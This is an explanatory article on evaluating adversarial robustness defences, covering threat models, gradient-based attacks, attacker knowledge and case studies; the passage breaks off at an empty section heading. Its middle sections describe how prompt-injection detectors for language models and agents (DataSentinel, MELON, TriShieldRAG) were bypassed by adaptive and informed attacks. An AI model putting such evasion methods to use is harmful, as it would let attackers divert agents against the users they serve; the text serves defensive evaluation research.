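# Special-case errors in evaluating adversarial robustness: altered gradients, randomness, attacks tuned to one defence, and mismatched threat models

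## What a robustness evaluation measures, and which errors depend on the defence

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For example, changes to a photograph's pixels that are too small for a person to notice can lead an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into classes, to name the wrong object with high confidence. Researchers have found the same weakness in malware detectors, speech recognisers and language models. A defence is a change to the model, its training or its handling of inputs that its designers expect to make such errors rarer. In a robustness evaluation, the evaluator tests whether it does by attacking the defended model and reporting how often its answers stay correct.

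Testing on random inputs is a poor substitute for an attack. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing the failure (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). An attacker looks for that failure directly, so the evaluator has to look for it too.

Carlini (2018) reports in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* that more than half of the defence papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a large machine-learning conference, claimed significantly more than their defences delivered. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that robustness to small, bounded changes remains largely unsolved and that many evaluations still lack rigour. Very often an attack fails only because the evaluator has applied it wrongly, which makes the defence look successful.

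### What a defence claims

Before anyone can test a defence, its designers have to state a threat model, which specifies the goals, capabilities and knowledge of the attacker it should withstand. Carlini and colleagues point out that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker with no limits could swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog.

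An attacker may aim for any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). In malware detection, for instance, a defender may care only about malicious programs that are classified as harmless.

Evaluations usually limit the attacker's capabilities by setting a maximum distance between the original input and the altered one. For images, the most common measure is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. A typical limit on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255, which lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The $\ell_2$ norm measures the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a limit on it permits a large change to a few pixels if the others barely change. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real attackers poorly, but they defend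 robustness under them as a necessary condition, because a model that fails under these limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

As for knowledge, a white-box attacker sees the model and the defence in full, while a black-box attacker sees only outputs.

An adaptive attack is one designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence it faces. Carlini explains the need for it with a toy cipher. Suppose an encryption scheme shifts every letter forward by 13 places, and the known attack shifts them back by 13. Changing the shift to 14 defeats that attack but adds no security, because the attacker will shift back by 14. Similarly, a defence that withstands only existing attacks may add no security against an attacker who adapts to it.

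### The worst-case loss and how attacks estimate it

Once the threat model is fixed, robustness has an exact definition. One common version, which Carlini and colleagues use, is the worst-case loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\Big[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input and $y$ is its correct label, drawn together from the distribution $\mathcal{X}$. The altered input is $x'$, the function $\mathcal{D}$ measures its distance from $x$, and $\epsilon$ is the limit on that distance. The model is $f$, and the loss $L$ grows as the model's answer gets worse. The maximum is the largest loss that any alteration within the limit can cause for a given input, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages that loss over inputs.

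If the loss $L$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the share of inputs for which at least one allowed alteration produces an error. Robust accuracy is the remainder, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Papers also report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) placed this expression inside a larger problem, which is to choose the model parameters that make the worst-case loss as small as possible. Attacking a model means solving the inner maximisation. The defence called adversarial training, which trains the model on the altered inputs that the attack returns, is a way of solving the outer minimisation.

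The maximum is what makes the quantity hard to compute. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and with a limit of 8 steps either way most of them can take 17 different values, so checking every allowed image is out of the question. Attacks search for a bad one instead. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which relies on the gradient, the list of slopes that shows how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel value. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit it has three steps:

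1. Start from a random point within the allowed distance of the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, and move every pixel value by a fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the allowed region, which here means clipping any value that has strayed too far from the original.

The attacker repeats the second and third steps, often hundreds of times, and may begin again from other random points. In symbols one round is

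$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{x^t} L(f(x^{t}),y))\big)$$

where $x^t$ is the image after $t$ rounds, $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each slope and $\Pi$ is the projection. Take a pixel with an original value of 100 and a limit of 8. If the search starts at 103, the step is 2 and the slope stays positive, the value goes to 105 and then 107. The next step would take it to 109, and the projection sets it to 108.

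The evaluator must choose several PGD settings, most importantly the step size and the loss, and poor choices weaken the attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that automatically shorten the step when progress stalls. One uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that does not change when all the model's scores are multiplied by a constant. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces an error. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that needs no gradient. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. RobustBench, a widely used ranking of robust models, still relies on AutoAttack in 2026.

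### Why a weak attack flatters the defence

The loss at the altered input an attack returns cannot exceed the maximum loss over all allowed inputs. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weaker attack gives a looser bound. Ordinary test accuracy has no comparable bias, because an average over a random sample is as likely to be too high as too low.

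In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) called the gap between a model's true loss and the loss measured with a particular attack the model's "obscurity" to that attack. PixelDefend, a defence that cleans an image before classifying it, had an accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 under the kind of attack its designers had used. A stronger attack reduced this to below 10%. The accuracy of a denoising defence on ImageNet fell from 75% to zero. They found no comparable drop from 47% for the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues.

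Croce and Hein's results suggest that loose bounds were the norm. They ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers and obtained a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. One model's robust accuracy fell from 31.4% to zero, and another's fell from 58.6% to 29.35%.

The measured robustness of a single defence can vary widely with the attack. k-Winners-Take-All, which replaces a network's usual activation function with a discontinuous one, classified 79.28% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly without an attack, and its designers reported 52.4% under attack. Croce and Hein tested the same model with four attacks. FAB found no adversarial examples, so accuracy stayed at 79.28%. PGD lowered it to 39.99% with the cross-entropy loss and to 32.34% with a different loss, and Square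 Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered it to 20.44%. Counting an image as lost if any of the four attacks succeeded gave 18.50%. Square Attack did best of the four, which is a symptom of gradient masking, a condition in which the gradient no longer leads to adversarial examples that still exist.

Even 18.50% is only an upper bound. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, add that its users cannot check how close its result is to the worst case, so a high score may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack. They propose selecting attacks from a large pool and measuring how much of the pool's combined strength the selection retains. On most of the 13 defences they held out for testing, the selections matched or exceeded AutoAttack. However, they still compare each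 selection with the best result in the pool, and an attack outside the pool could do better.

A lower bound on true robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof, and for most networks nobody can compute a bound high enough to be useful. Where a proof does exist, it limits how far the upper bound from an attack can be from the true value. One model for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, has a verified robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. Its true robust accuracy on those test images must lie between the two. Its designers had reported 96.38% from their own attack, which was too high.

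A successful attack is therefore stronger evidence than a failed one. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which studies attacks that paraphrase text, treats one successful paraphrase as proof of vulnerability, but a failed attack as information only about the search used, which the evaluator should report alongside the result.

### Errors that make a defence look worse

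The upper-bound argument holds only if the altered input lies within the claimed limits and the evaluator counts errors as the claim implies. Otherwise, an evaluation can understate robustness.

Suppose a defence is claimed to withstand changes with an $\ell_2$ norm of at most 1.5. An attack that changes every pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, may well fool the model, but on a CIFAR-10 image such a change can have an $\ell_2$ norm of about 5.5, far above the claimed limit. Carlini and colleagues consider such results useful research because they show where a defence stops helping in practice, but do not count them as breaking the defence.

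Some defences make fresh random choices each time they handle an input, so they can classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) note in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that if the chance of a right answer is $p$ on each run, the chance of $N$ right answers in a row is $p^N$. With $p$ at 99% and a hundred runs, that is about 37%, so an evaluator who records a break after any single wrong answer will fail the defence on most such images. That score is wrong for a claim about one attempt, but correct for a claim about an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly, which Lucas and colleagues argue is a real concern.

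### The 2019 checklist

The fullest attempt to catalogue evaluation errors is the three-tier checklist in the 2019 paper by Carlini and colleagues. It is still used well outside its original field. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) relies on it to justify testing models with AutoAttack.

| Tier | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Common severe flaws | State a precise threat model; run adaptive attacks; release code and trained models; report accuracy without an attack; run basic sanity tests; plot attack success against the size of the allowed change; check that adaptive attacks beat all others; describe every attack and its settings |
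| Common pitfalls | Use a diverse set of attacks; include attacks that need no gradient; transfer adversarial examples from a similar model; average over the random choices of a randomised defence; approximate components that are not differentiable; confirm that attacks have converged; examine attack settings; compare with earlier work; test broader threat models for general-purpose defences |
| Special-case pitfalls | Look for provable bounds; attack with random noise; try both targeted and untargeted attacks; remove parts of the defence and attack what remains; validate any new attack on other defences; consider domains other than images; report success example by example |

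An error in the severe tier can invalidate a robustness claim. The common pitfalls include checks that are irrelevant to large categories of defence but important wherever they apply. The checklist puts randomness and non-differentiable components in this tier rather than under special cases. The special-case tier holds other checks, which many evaluations do not need but which can expose a flaw in some evaluations or add supporting evidence.

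Reporting example by example means taking the most damaging attack for each input, then averaging over the inputs. If two attacks each fool 20% of the images, and they never both fool the same image, robust accuracy is 80% against either attack alone but 60% against the pair.

The tiers rank errors by how serious and how common they are, but the more important distinction from here on is whether an error can affect any evaluation or only some. Running PGD for too few steps can spoil the evaluation of any defence. Other errors arise only with certain kinds of defence or claim, and the discussion below covers these, whichever tier they are in. A mismatched threat model is in the severe tier, a mishandled random defence is among the common pitfalls, and a new attack that nobody has validated on other defences is among the special cases.

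Carlini and colleagues warn against treating their list as a pass-or-fail test. They call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, because a completely ineffective defence could probably satisfy all of them, while some of the strongest known defences, including adversarial training, do not. Croce and Hein later found that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could evaluate their defences poorly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences, almost all of which their designers had already tested with adaptive attacks. Some of those designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to their own.

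## Stating what the attacker knows

An attacker has to know something about a defence to adapt an attack to it. Anyone who claims that a defence is robust therefore has to state how much the attacker knows, and the evaluator has to test the defence against an attacker who knows at least that much.

### Levels of knowledge

A common scale for what the attacker knows has three levels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) took this scale from earlier work by Battista Biggio and colleagues and applied it to detectors, components that flag altered inputs so the system can reject them.

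- An unaware attacker has the classifier but does not know that a detector is in place. Papers often call this the "zero-knowledge" attacker.
- A partly informed attacker knows which kind of detector is in place and how its designers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.
- A fully informed attacker also has the detector's parameters, and can try to fool the classifier and the detector together.

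These levels describe what the attacker knows about the defence, which is separate from access to the model. Carlini and Wagner's unaware attacker has all of the classifier's weights, while someone who has read a paper about a defence may have no access to any model.

Common labels obscure this difference. *Divided We Fall* (2025) defines a black-box attacker as one who knows nothing about the model or about the presence of any defence, which combines the two kinds of knowledge. The "limited-knowledge" attacker in *Gradient Similarity* (2018), a paper about another detector, lacks the classifier's parameters, but Carlini and Wagner's attacker of the same name usually has them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) notes that earlier papers often used the same term, whether white-box, grey-box, black-box or no-box, for slightly different threat models.

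Listing what the attacker has is safer than using a label. *Obfuscated Gradients* argues that any compelling threat model should, at minimum, let the attacker know the model's architecture and training algorithm and query the model. *SoK* (2024), a framework for describing attackers' knowledge, adds data, computing resources, code and the settings used in training.

### The study of ten detectors

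Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers at these levels. For the unaware attacker, they ran a strong attack on the unprotected classifier and checked whether the detector flagged the results. Six of the ten did significantly worse than their designers had believed. One of these six, which uses the classifier's inner layers as input, had caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images.

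Some detectors work against an attacker who is unaware of them but fail against one who is fully informed. One defence retrains the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of the unaware attacker's images, but the fully informed attacker succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger on average than those needed against the unprotected classifier.

Carlini and Wagner found that an attacker who knew a defence's design but not its weights did almost as well as one who had both. To simulate this attacker, they split the training data in half and trained a defended model on each half. The attacker had full access to one model and used it to prepare adversarial examples for the other. These worked 98% of the time, the same rate as without the defence, and the changes were 4% larger.

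Five of the ten detectors gave no extra robustness against a fully informed attacker, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

An attack that uses full knowledge of a defence can still fail if it is badly designed. One of the detectors switches off random parts of the network and flags an image if the answers vary too much. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's first fully informed attack. They worked out that their loss function suited this defence poorly, replaced it, and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, they could have truthfully reported testing against a fully informed attacker and still have overestimated the defence.

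The study unintentionally gave other researchers a precedent for testing against an unaware attacker. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues explain that the 2017 study included this attacker only to show that some defences failed even against one this weak. They add that its authors regret not having made this explicit, and they discourage citing the study to support that threat model. Resisting an unaware attacker is only the bare minimum for a defence, so a defence that fails this test is certainly broken.

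### What a defender may keep secret

The case for assuming an informed attacker comes from cryptography. Kerckhoffs' 1883 principle holds that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows its design. Cryptographers follow it by publishing a cipher's algorithm and hiding only the key. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to black-box threat models too, because even if an attacker has no access to the model's parameters, it is not reasonable to assume that the defence algorithm will stay secret.

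A defender may still withhold a small amount of information, but Carlini and colleagues require that the secret be easy to replace if it leaks and that an attacker who queries the system be unable to extract any information about it.

Fresh randomness passes both tests. If a defence draws new random numbers at each run, every run replaces the secret, and what an attacker learns about one draw does not help to predict the next. The attacker still knows the distribution that the numbers come from. (An attacker who can learn the draws themselves is a different case, which belongs with randomised defences.)

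A fixed random vector that the defence adds to the model's output passes the first test, because it is easy to replace, but fails the second. Suppose the undefended model gives an image the scores 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 for three classes, and the defended system returns 2.3, 0.1 and −0.8. An attacker who can work out the undefended scores can subtract them from the returned scores and find the vector, 0.3, −0.4 and 0.2, after a single query. The attacker can recover any replacement vector just as quickly.

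A hidden prompt, an instruction to a language model that the attacker supposedly does not know, is harder to judge. Its owner can reword it in seconds. Unlike a random key, however, a prompt has a particular purpose, and an attacker who knows that purpose can guess roughly what the prompt contains. The attacker may not need the exact wording.

### Data Sentinel

Two defences against prompt injection show how much hiding information from the attacker matters in practice. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction in outside text that a language model will read, such as a web page or email, so that the model carries out the attacker's task instead of the user's.

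*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector built around a secret key, a random string of seven characters. A separate detection model is given an instruction to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, which is the outside text being checked. If the model returns the key, the system treats the text as clean. If it does not, the system treats the text as containing an injected instruction. Liu and colleagues trained the detection model to be unusually prone to following injected instructions, which makes the detector more sensitive.

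Their statement of what the attacker knows is a good example to follow. The attacker knows everything except the key, including the application, the weights of both language models and the wording of the detection instruction. They justify keeping the key secret by analogy with cryptography. The key also does well on the two tests, since the defender can draw a new one immediately and the attacker does not receive the detection model's reply.

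Liu and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks of their own on the detector. It missed at most 6% of the contaminated texts, except when the user's task and the attacker's were both sentiment analysis. In that case it missed 87%. They concluded that the detector remained highly effective as long as the two tasks differed.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested that conclusion in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), as part of a wider study of defences for language models. Their attacker was a language model that had the method section of the Data Sentinel paper. It proposed texts and was trained by reinforcement learning on the score each one received. The user's task was sentiment analysis and the attacker's was spam detection, or the other way round. The attack bypassed the detector in every case, and the diverted model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well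 as it would have without a defence. Scores stayed low early in training and then rose abruptly, so a shorter search might have confirmed the original result.

The comparison is complicated because the attacker's score depended partly on how likely the detection model was to return the secret key. If that was the key in use, the attacker received feedback that Liu and colleagues' threat model rules out.

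Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, largely remove this doubt. Their attacker knows the design but not the key or the weights, and runs no optimisation. Detection rates fell as low as 1.5%, and the attacker's task succeeded in up to 88% of cases. The researchers attribute the weakness to the design, which puts the key and the outside text in the same prompt. The detection model therefore has access to the key when it processes the attacker's instruction, and its training has made it more likely to follow that instruction.

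The key stayed secret throughout, but this did not help the defence. An evaluator should therefore check whether an attack needs the secret, as well as whether the secret can be kept.

### MELON

The second defence, *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), protects agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email or bank transfers. It runs the agent twice, first with the user's request and then with the request replaced by a neutral prompt that asks for a summary of the material retrieved so far. If both runs lead to similar tool calls, the calls cannot have come from the user's request, and the system reports an injection.

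Zhu and colleagues let the attacker alter what the agent retrieves in their threat model, but do not state whether the attacker knows about the defence, MELON. They tested four fixed attack templates, none designed against MELON, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks. The average attack success rate was 0.24% with GPT-4o and 1.27% with Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 16.06% and 28.50% without a defence.

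According to Nasr and colleagues, MELON implicitly relies on the attacker not knowing the neutral prompt. Zhu and colleagues tried four other versions of that prompt and attack success stayed between 0.95% and 1.43%, so it is easy to replace. But they printed the original in their appendix, so an attacker who has read the paper knows what kind of prompt to expect.

Nasr and colleagues used an automated search in which a language model rewrote the injected text based on feedback from the defended agent. They ran the search once without giving the model any information about MELON, and once with full details of the paper and its implementation.

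| Attack on Llama-3.3-70B | Knowledge of MELON | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | None | 23% |
| Search with feedback | None | 76% |
| Search with feedback | Paper and implementation | 95% |
| Search with feedback, no defence in place | Not applicable | 100% |

The 76% is evidence that an attacker who has never heard of MELON can defeat it in about three-quarters of these scenarios, if they can send up to 800 queries to the defended agent and see the results. Keeping the design secret is therefore not enough. The figure is not the chance that a single attempt succeeds. It also doesn't apply to the unaware attacker of the 2017 study, who prepared everything on an unprotected model and never saw how the detector responded. In Nasr and colleagues' search, nobody described the defence to the attacker, but each response carried some information about it.

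The 95% attack success rate is the relevant figure for judging a claim that MELON is robust. It is a lower bound on what a fully informed attacker can achieve with this model on this benchmark, and it is only 5 percentage points below the result with no defence. It does not predict how often attackers will succeed in practice, because many will have neither the knowledge nor the queries this attack requires.

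Knowing less lowered this search's success rate by 19 points, or about 15 of the 80 scenarios in the benchmark subset. Nasr and colleagues made one run per scenario and report high variance between runs, so another search could produce a noticeably different gap. Their 23% for the fixed template is far above Zhu and colleagues' 1.27%, and they used only part of the benchmark, so comparisons within the table are safer than comparisons between the two papers.

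### TriShieldRAG

An attacker can benefit from knowing a defence's design even without searching for a better attack. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers questions using documents that the system fetches from a store, so anyone who can add documents to the store can plant false answers. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence with three layers: a guard that scores each document for suspicious features, a ranking that favours trustworthy documents, and a vote among language models from three vendors.

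The attacker who was unaware of the defence reused planted documents from an earlier study. On Natural Questions, a standard question-answering dataset, the defence reduced attack success from 79% to 1%.

Their informed attacker had "simply read the specification", which showed that the guard relied on a particular formatting feature. The attacker left that feature out and kept the false claims the same. The attacker optimised nothing, queried no model and had no access to the retriever, yet all 500 planted documents passed the guard. Attack success was 62% with the defence and 56% without it. On a second dataset, HotpotQA, it was 85% with the defence and 86% without.

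The defence had only barely blocked the unaware attacker. That attacker's documents scored exactly 0.500, the threshold for blocking, and the whole score came from a single indicator. Once the guard failed, the other two layers could not compensate, because both worked from the same retrieved documents. When most of those documents were false, the false ones ranked higher and all three models gave the same wrong answer.

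The 62% success rate against the defence has to be compared with 56%, because leaving out the formatting feature also weakened the attack on an undefended system, from 79% to 56%. An evaluator who compared 62% with 79% would credit the defence with 17 points of protection it did not provide.

Before measuring attack success, Mohanty and colleagues ran every planted document through the real guard, and they would have aborted the test if any had failed to get past it. This check, which other evaluators could copy, confirmed that the informed attacker evaded the guard. One passage in their paper still describes a test against an informed attacker as future work, although the results include one. A reviewer should therefore determine what the attacker knows from the experiment itself.

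Mohanty and colleagues call their attacker minimal, so even this result is not a worst case. An attacker who could query the models or optimise the planted text might do better.

### The case for a less informed attacker

Defenders can fairly object that white-box tests give attackers more access than most real attackers have. *Divided We Fall* argues that real adversaries cannot obtain full access to a model and its training data, so white-box attacks are mainly a research tool. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) cites a paper with "real attackers don't compute gradients" in its title. Zhu and colleagues left out white-box attacks because most agents run on commercial models whose weights are not public. Mohanty and colleagues point out that anyone who can edit a shared wiki can plant a document, whereas attacking the retriever directly takes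 much more access.

Some evidence suggests that a defence can hinder people who do not know about it. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which participants wrote injections by hand without knowing which defences they might face. In the one scenario that tested MELON, the share of successful submissions fell from 11.1% to 0.4% with one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%, with GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting. Participants still produced 69 successful injections against MELON. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can help block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

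How much the objection matters depends on the purpose of the defence. Carlini and colleagues note that the designers of a spam filter may assume that attackers cannot reach the model directly. They contrast this with a self-driving car's vision system, where the aim may be to find the worst case, so what a typical attacker knows hardly matters.

Even for the spam filter, the objection supports withholding weights or limiting queries better than it supports withholding the design. TriShieldRAG's informed attacker needed only a description of the design, without weights or queries. Weights are not an ideal secret either, because replacing them means retraining the model, and Carlini and Wagner's partly informed attacker often succeeded without them.

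### Testing and labelling partial knowledge

Carlini and Wagner consider testing a partly informed attacker worthwhile only if an attacker unaware of the defence has failed and a fully informed one has succeeded. A partly informed attacker can use any attack that works without knowledge of the defence, and cannot succeed if a fully informed attacker cannot.

The last step holds for the best possible attacks, but an evaluator only runs particular ones. When a defence masks the gradient, as k-Winners-Take-All does, a black-box search can do better than a white-box attack. The evaluator should then suspect the white-box attack and repair it before drawing conclusions about how much secrecy adds to robustness.

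When both conditions hold, the partly informed test measures how much protection the withheld information provides. Withholding it gave the defence with the extra class almost no protection. The result also depends on the number of queries and the feedback from each, so the report needs to include both.

A report should state what the attacker knew in the same sentence as the result. For TriShieldRAG on Natural Questions, an accurate summary would be: "Attack success was 1% for an attacker unaware of the defence (79% without the defence), and 62% for an attacker who knew its design but had no access to its models (56% without the defence)." A phrase such as "robust in the black-box setting" would omit whether the attacker knew the defence's design, which mattered most here.

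### A template for stating attacker knowledge

The right-hand column fills in the template for the 95% result against MELON.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the defence | Whether the attacker is unaware, partly informed or fully informed, and from which papers or code | Fully informed, from the paper and implementation |
| Access to the model | Weights, scores or final outputs only | Outputs of the defended agent |
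| Queries | How many, and what each one returns | Up to 800 per scenario, with the agent's response |
| Resources | Data, code, training settings and computing power | Ample computing power |
| Secrets | What the defender withholds, how to replace it, why queries do not reveal it, and whether an attack needs it | None |
| Claim and test | Any difference between the attacker in the claim and the attacker in the test | The original claim does not specify knowledge of the defence |
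| Result | Success of the same attack with and without the defence | 95% with, 100% without |

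## Keeping the attack within the limits the defence claims

A threat model limits what the attacker knows, and also the size and type of change to the input, the number of queries, the computing time and the use of the model's weights. An attack that exceeds the stated limits may be useful research, but Carlini and colleagues do not count it as refuting the defence's claim. Designers, in turn, may not claim protection against kinds of attack they have not tested.

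### DiffBreak and the type of change

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) attacked two purification defences, DiffPure and GDMP. Both add random noise to an image, which is meant to mask the attacker's changes, and then remove the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. Because the outcome varies, Kassis and colleagues purified several copies of each image and took the classifier's most common answer (a majority vote).

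They ran AutoAttack under the usual per-pixel limits (8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet), then their own low-frequency attack, which makes smooth changes and has no per-pixel limit. Accuracies are for 256 images, so 0.39% is a single image.

| Classifier and defence | Copies per vote | No attack | Per-pixel attack | Low-frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, DiffPure | 128 | 92.19% | 47.72% | 3.13% |
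| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, GDMP | 128 | 92.19% | 32.81% | 0.39% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2, DiffPure | 8 | 77.02% | 29.69% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S, DiffPure | 8 | 77.34% | 32.81% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S, GDMP | 8 | 75.00% | 32.83% | 0.39% |

Ordinary attacks change each pixel sharply relative to its neighbours, and the defence's noise easily masks such a pattern. The low-frequency attack spreads each change over the surrounding area. It passes the altered image through a chain of filters that replace every pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and it learns separate weights for each pixel. In simplified form, it minimises

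$$\ell\big(F(x+\delta),y\big)+c\cdot\max\{\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,F(x+\delta))-0.05,\;0\}$$

where $\delta$ is a direct change to the image, $F$ is the chain of filters and $c$ is a large constant. The loss $\ell$ falls as the defended classifier moves away from the correct label $y$. LPIPS measures how different two images look by comparing the features a neural network extracts from them. The second term is zero until LPIPS exceeds 0.05, and the attack discards any image that ends above that value.

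This expression doesn't limit how much any single pixel can change. An attack could brighten a patch of sky by 20 steps, fading the change out towards the edges, and LPIPS might stay below 0.05 even though 20 steps is well over the limit of 8. A claim about 8/255 concerns the worst image within that distance, so an error on an image further away is not evidence about it. An error on a low-frequency image within 8/255 would count. An evaluator can check whether each successful image is within the limit by measuring its largest pixel change.

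The per-pixel claim must therefore be judged by the per-pixel results, which weaken it. DiffPure's designers had reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a smaller classifier. Kassis and colleagues used an exact gradient and reduced this to 48.05% under the same limit and scoring rule.

Kassis and colleagues reply that evaluations concentrate too heavily on attacks with per-pixel and similar limits. They argue that an LPIPS threshold of 0.05 guarantees an imperceptible change, and that DiffPure's designers had themselves tested the defence against StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels around and has no per-pixel limit either. The StAdv argument is stronger, because reporting such a test leads readers to expect protection beyond per-pixel changes, and the low-frequency attack tests that expectation fairly. The claimed guarantee is overstated, because the threshold comes from earlier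 work and Kassis and colleagues support it with sample images, not a new study of human viewers. They did apply the same standard to StAdv, setting it aside because it visibly damaged the ImageNet images, even though it also defeated the defences under majority vote.

### Claims of general robustness

The low-frequency attack also reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier protected by DiffPure to 0.78%. Carlini and colleagues describe adversarial training as a defence against one specific threat model, so this result falls outside what it claims. The result would be strong evidence against a claim that the same system is robust in general.

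For general claims of robustness on images, Carlini and colleagues suggest starting with random rotations and shifts, common corruptions, and Gaussian noise of increasing strength. An evaluator can search rotations and shifts by brute force, so gradient masking cannot hide a failure. The designers must not train on these changes, because the tests would then no longer measure how well robustness carries over to changes not seen in training.

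An average over several types of change can hide a serious weakness. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between the average and worst-case robustness of leading CIFAR-10 models. It also cites MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 models against 9 attacks at 20 strengths each and found worst-case accuracy below random guessing. Worst-case accuracy depends on the strengths included, because a large enough change defeats any model. For example, an attacker who can change each pixel by half the full range can turn every image into the same solid grey. A paper that makes a general claim of robustness should therefore report the changes tested, their strengths and the worst result.

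### Defences against attackers who only query

Some designers assume that the attacker can query the model but will never have its weights. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, defend against attackers who use the returned scores. Such an attacker submits slightly different images and works out which changes narrow the gap between the top class and the runner-up. The defence alters the scores to make this inference misleading. If $f$ is the true gap and $\tilde f$ the gap the attacker observes, the defence looks for scores that minimise

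$$\langle\nabla_x f(x),\nabla_x\tilde f(x)\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\hat y-\tilde y\|_1\le 0.5$$

where $\hat y$ holds the model's real probabilities and $\tilde y$ the returned ones. The inner product is negative when the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions. The classifier itself stays the same, and so does its top label.

The defence lowered the success rate of Square Attack on CIFAR-10 from 99.38% to 30.71% when the attack was limited to 1,000 queries per image and a change of 12.75/255 per pixel. Javeri and colleagues also tried two adaptive versions of Square Attack on an ImageNet classifier, and the better one succeeded 30.12% of the time. The ordinary Square Attack had already reached 33.83% on that classifier, which is higher than the rate they present as a worst case. Their results support only the claim that the defence hinders the score-based attacks they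 tested within 1,000 queries.

An attacker who receives scores can use the top label and ignore the rest. The defence never changes that label, so an attack that uses only labels works exactly as it would without the defence. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) tested one such attack, RayS, on an undefended ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier. RayS needed a median of 328 queries to reduce the median per-pixel change to 8/255. Javeri and colleagues also used a ResNet-50 and allowed more queries and a larger change, so RayS would probably defeat their defence on at least half the images. Excluding RayS restricts the attacker's method, which Carlini and colleagues hold that a threat model should not do.

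The tests provide no evidence about an attacker who has the weights, but the defence's design offers no protection against one. Such an attacker can compute the classifier's true gradient without the altered scores, and any image that changes the classifier's label also changes the label the defended system returns. The same holds for transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares images on a similar model and sends only the finished images to the target. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) treats transfer attacks as the most realistic threat, since owners usually guard their weights.

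### Defences that watch the query history

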